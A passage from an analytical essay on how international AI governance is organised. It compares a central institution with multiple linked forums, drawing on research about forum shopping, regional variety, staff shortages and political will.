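Slowness and brittleness count against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38 per cent, although those talks also covered much more than tariffs. Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a large institution may fail to adapt when the problem changes or fall under the influence of the companies it deals with, since lobbyists have only one body to win over. If it becomes ineffective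 but survives, it can block a better replacement. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation reduce this danger. The Global Dialogue's 2027 review is already one such safeguard.

A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without Senate approval, but the country later withdrew.

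The remaining two considerations, policy coordination and states' freedom to choose between forums, can favour either side. Separate secretariats sometimes coordinate without a higher authority, and a collection of trade agreements grew into the WTO, though that took decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a badly designed one that governments could not get rid of might be worse than scattered forums. They expected scattered forums to persist for the time being. They recommended monitoring whether the forums' rules conflict and whether the forums coordinate and fill gaps, and suggested that the OECD or a UN coordination board regularly review the findings.

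### The case for linked forums

Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to consolidate AI governance. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can send data by another route if one connection fails. They argue that having several forums work on the same topic protects against the failure of any one of them and creates natural experiments, in which some approaches succeed and others don't. They accept that this involves some duplication.

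Kerry and colleagues think small, like-minded groups can move faster and larger groups can build on the results. Their main example began in 2016, when Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers. The OECD took on the work and adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then based its own on them. The Hiroshima code took a similar route, from the G7 to a Friends Group of 49 more governments and to the OECD's reporting framework.

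The comparison with the internet works better for institutions than for people. A second cable is useful because it still works when an anchor cuts the first. But if one official handles the G7, the OECD and the network, her resignation weakens her country's work in all three. Extra forums can protect against a deadlocked negotiation or a host with other interests. The EU's code of practice, for instance, built on companies' summit commitments while the summits moved on to other subjects. But extra forums don't protect against a staff shortage, and they may make it worse.

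In April 2026 the same research group held a discussion on how to cope with the growing number of principles, codes and standards. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, report that participants broadly agreed that the number was not itself the problem. But some argued that reconciling overlapping requirements diverts energy from improving practice, and that this falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies that use AI. Participants suggested maps showing how far a company that follows one framework already meets the others. These could also save a policy official days of comparing texts. However, someone with expertise would have to update the maps, because participants wanted them to stay current in a field that can change within a week.

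Other researchers would keep many forums but organise them better. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) propose strengthening existing institutions and the coordination between them. Federica Marconi, a researcher at Italy's Institute of International Affairs, gives similar advice in CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*, adding that governments should do this instead of creating new institutions. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, would give each forum a niche. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technology, the Council of Europe with human rights, and the UN with unequal access to AI. Velasco argues that the summits need a distinct purpose, and this proposal extends that argument to the whole field. The division would save officials time only if forums stayed within their niches, and nobody has the authority to make them.

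### Small meetings and regional rules

During the Delhi summit, the London research institute Chatham House said in *Do AI summits work?* (2026) that the event was too crowded and had too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommended an approach it calls "splintering to scale", in which smaller expert or regional meetings develop and test solutions that large gatherings could then spread.

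Most of its examples take up little of officials' time, including the International AI Safety Report, an annual conference of AI safety researchers, and an effort by civil society groups to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Scientists and campaigners do much of this work, and governments can join when there is something to adopt. Small meetings of officials each take less preparation than a summit, but they add to officials' workload if the summit also goes ahead.

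In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue for regional variety. They studied 327 policy documents and press releases that APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 published between 2015 and 2024. A language model did the initial coding, and the researchers then checked quotations and developed themes by hand. All four forums shared ten priorities, including skills, work, climate and gender equality, but they preferred different tools. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favoured supervised trials, ASEAN wanted safeguards on automated decisions, and the G20 called for more representative training data. The researchers call such tools functionally equivalent and argue that governments can cooperate without adopting the same rules if their different rules achieve the same result.

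The study is better evidence of a shared agenda than of equivalent results. Policy documents record intentions, and a supervised trial may reduce bias far more or less than a requirement for better data. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares American, EU and Chinese policy texts, warns against mistaking similar language about AI safety for real agreement. People with technical knowledge have to check whether two tools do the same job. The network's first joint test showed that comparing even simple scores takes a lot of work.

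Turobov and colleagues also suggest that different forums lead on different subjects, so that the others can adapt the lead forum's work. The African Union and ASEAN would lead on agriculture, APEC on health and ASEAN on cybersecurity. This could save small ministries a lot of drafting, but some of the choices have little support. The evidence for choosing APEC on health is an APEC report on a hospital tool that detected diabetic eye disease with 96 per cent accuracy, and the tool's accuracy has little to do with APEC's ability to write rules.

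### What a second forum adds

The G20's 2019 AI principles are a useful test of what a second forum adds, because they repeat an existing text. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), they follow the OECD's principles and place no direct legal obligation on anyone. But *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) notes that China and Russia belong to the G20 and not to the OECD. The G20 added little content but brought in two major powers, with little extra work because the OECD had already done most of the drafting.

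A second forum adds less when its members already meet elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that 14 of its 20 jurisdictions belong to GPAI and 16 to the Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process, so at least ten must belong to both. The overlap is probably smaller among countries in general, because the researchers considered participation in international AI governance when choosing the sample.

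Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an earlier inventory of more than 100 AI governance institutions whose functions differ little. This suggests a good deal of repetition. They also compared 15 institutions and agreements themselves, and found clearer differences in who may join and in whether they emphasize rights and safety or development. Two forums can therefore do similar work for different groups of countries.

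Natural experiments would be a stronger reason for having two forums with the same members. To learn from one, governments need forums that try different methods, a common measure of success, and someone to compare the results. Kerry and colleagues give no example of governments comparing two forums' methods in this way and dropping the one that worked less well. GPAI and the OECD's AI programme merged because of the dispute over hosting, not because of a comparison of results.

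The meetings planned for 2027 could show whether a second forum adds anything. The Global Dialogue is supposed to reach common understandings in May, and the Geneva summit follows in June. The summit will have added something if its text contains evidence or commitments missing from the May text, or if governments that objected in May support it. If it repeats the same points with support from fewer countries, officials will have cleared them twice. A year later, researchers could also ask ministries whether they had changed a rule, test or budget because of the summit's text.

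### Who gains from a choice of forums

Governments sometimes move a subject to another forum, or create a new one, to get a better result. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping and note that the United States led most of the successful cases. When the UN's trade and development body took up intellectual property, rich countries pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Weaker players can also change forums, as when campaigners and some governments took a ban on landmines out of a slow UN process, which led to the Ottawa Treaty.

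In 2019, for example, the United States blocked a Canadian and French proposal at the G7 for an international panel on AI. Negotiations moved to the OECD, and the plan became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

China has created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, interpret it as an attempt to contest the rules of existing institutions. GPAI and the Council of Europe's convention expect members to share certain values, but the Chinese organisation would admit any sovereign state and put development first. None of the established bodies the researchers compared it with did both. In June 2026 they gave the organisation only one point out of five for formal structure, which includes a budget and voting rules. The founding agreement, signed in Shanghai the next month, leaves members with most of the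 work of building the organisation.

Open membership may appeal to countries that other forums have excluded. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how older bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the African Union select members by wealth or region. But a government can benefit from a choice of forums only if an official has time to compare them. Cihon and colleagues warn that powerful actors can more easily send people to every parallel forum than small ones can. The research on trade delegations is consistent with this warning but does not prove it.

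Small teams can also benefit from having several forums. Kenya could take its resolution on AI and the environment to an assembly that meets in Nairobi, whereas a central AI body might have given the subject a low priority. ASEAN deals with American, Chinese and Indian AI initiatives at the same time, and Turobov and colleagues quote a 2024 statement in which it merely "noted" China's proposals. A government or regional body can note a proposal in one line without committing any staff.

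A central institution would not guarantee small countries an equal part. Some developing members of the WTO had no mission in Geneva, where it is based. Turobov and colleagues quote a 2024 African Union complaint that most meetings take place in developed countries, where travel costs are high. For a one-person delegation, where meetings are held and how many sessions run at once matter more than whether one institution or six organises them.

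Researchers would need to know who proposed each change to a text and which changes survived, in several forums over several years, to find out who gains from having many forums. If small governments' share of the surviving changes fell as forums multiplied, especially in technical groups, the crowded calendar would probably be hurting them. If they often won in one forum what they had lost in another, having a choice of forums would make up for at least part of the extra work. Forums would have to publish their drafts and amendments for researchers to check this.

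### Whether staff or political will is the tighter limit

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, gives mainly political reasons for the lack of binding agreements. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Larger negotiating teams would change neither position. The United States also boycotted the 2025 G20 summit despite having enough diplomats to attend.

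Wilkinson and colleagues also describe a shortage of expertise. The diplomats who would have to negotiate an AI agreement remain largely unaware of AI's implications, and regulators can't hire enough technical staff to match AI companies. Britain's initial commitment to its AI institute, £100 million over two years, was less than major AI companies spend in a week.

Past crises offer a rough way to judge whether political will or a shortage of officials limits agreement more. According to Chatham House, after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 governments agreed on binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. They didn't first have to train a new generation of nuclear experts, so political will must have been the tighter limit. But many governments already had such experts, whereas far fewer could staff a technical negotiation on AI at short notice. Even if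 a crisis made leaders willing to act, a lack of officials could delay or weaken the agreement. The cases are also selective, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that not every crisis changes governance.

The answer probably depends on the task. A lack of political will in Washington and Beijing holds back binding limits on the most advanced AI more than a shortage of staff does, and other governments can't make up for it by hiring. Staff matter more for technical work that governments have agreed to do and nobody opposes, as with late national reports under the Stockholm Convention.

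The two limits are also connected, because governments decide how many people to hire. Doubling the American testing centre's budget would cost the US government very little, so the centre is small more because of the government's priorities than because of a lack of money. A country like Saint Kitts and Nevis has much less choice about how many people it hires.

The Paris Call could provide better evidence. Its six governments volunteered, so none should object to writing a common approach to evaluation. Only Canada and France belong to the network in their own right. If those two did most of the work and the other four contributed little, a lack of testers would be a plausible explanation. If none of the six contributed, weak commitment would be more likely. The evidence for weak commitment would be even stronger if a signatory hired more testers and still did not do its part.

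### Remedies that get in each other's way

The researchers disagree more about how the system should eventually look than about what to do next. Cihon et al. wanted to observe the existing forums before deciding on a central body, while Kerry et al. and Turobov et al. oppose forcing everyone into one structure or model.

Several sources also see value in shared evidence. Chatham House thinks that scientist-led reports can build trust between rival governments. Kerry and colleagues credit research at the OECD and GPAI with helping governments reach consensus faster, and Turobov and colleagues want regulators to share the results of monitoring and live tests. Sharing evidence is among the least demanding forms of cooperation for officials, because many forums can use a single good assessment.

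Wider access has broad support too, but it can conflict with saving time. Suppose ten countries each spend 20 days writing guidance on a new kind of test, or 200 days in total. If 100 other governments that had no part in the drafting then spend five days each deciding whether to adopt it, they add 500 days. They may also reject it and start again elsewhere. Chatham House warns that small meetings can reproduce the imbalances of power that have held back larger ones. Rotating seats and a round of comments before the text is final would reduce this risk, but would also slow the small group somewhat.

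Giving each forum its own niche would reduce overlap but also remove some of the backup that Kerry and colleagues value. If only the summits dealt with advanced AI, a host that left it off the agenda, as India largely did, could halt international work on it for a year or more. Choosing a lead forum for each subject would create a similar dependence, because the other forums would have to wait for its work and accept its priorities.

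Kerry and colleagues particularly want poorer countries to have better access to standards bodies. The ISO/IEC committee on AI already has members from 59 countries, more than the OECD or GPAI. But a new member that wants to influence a standard must send someone who can follow the technical discussion. For a ministry with one AI official, the right to comment on drafts in writing may be more useful than a seat on the committee.
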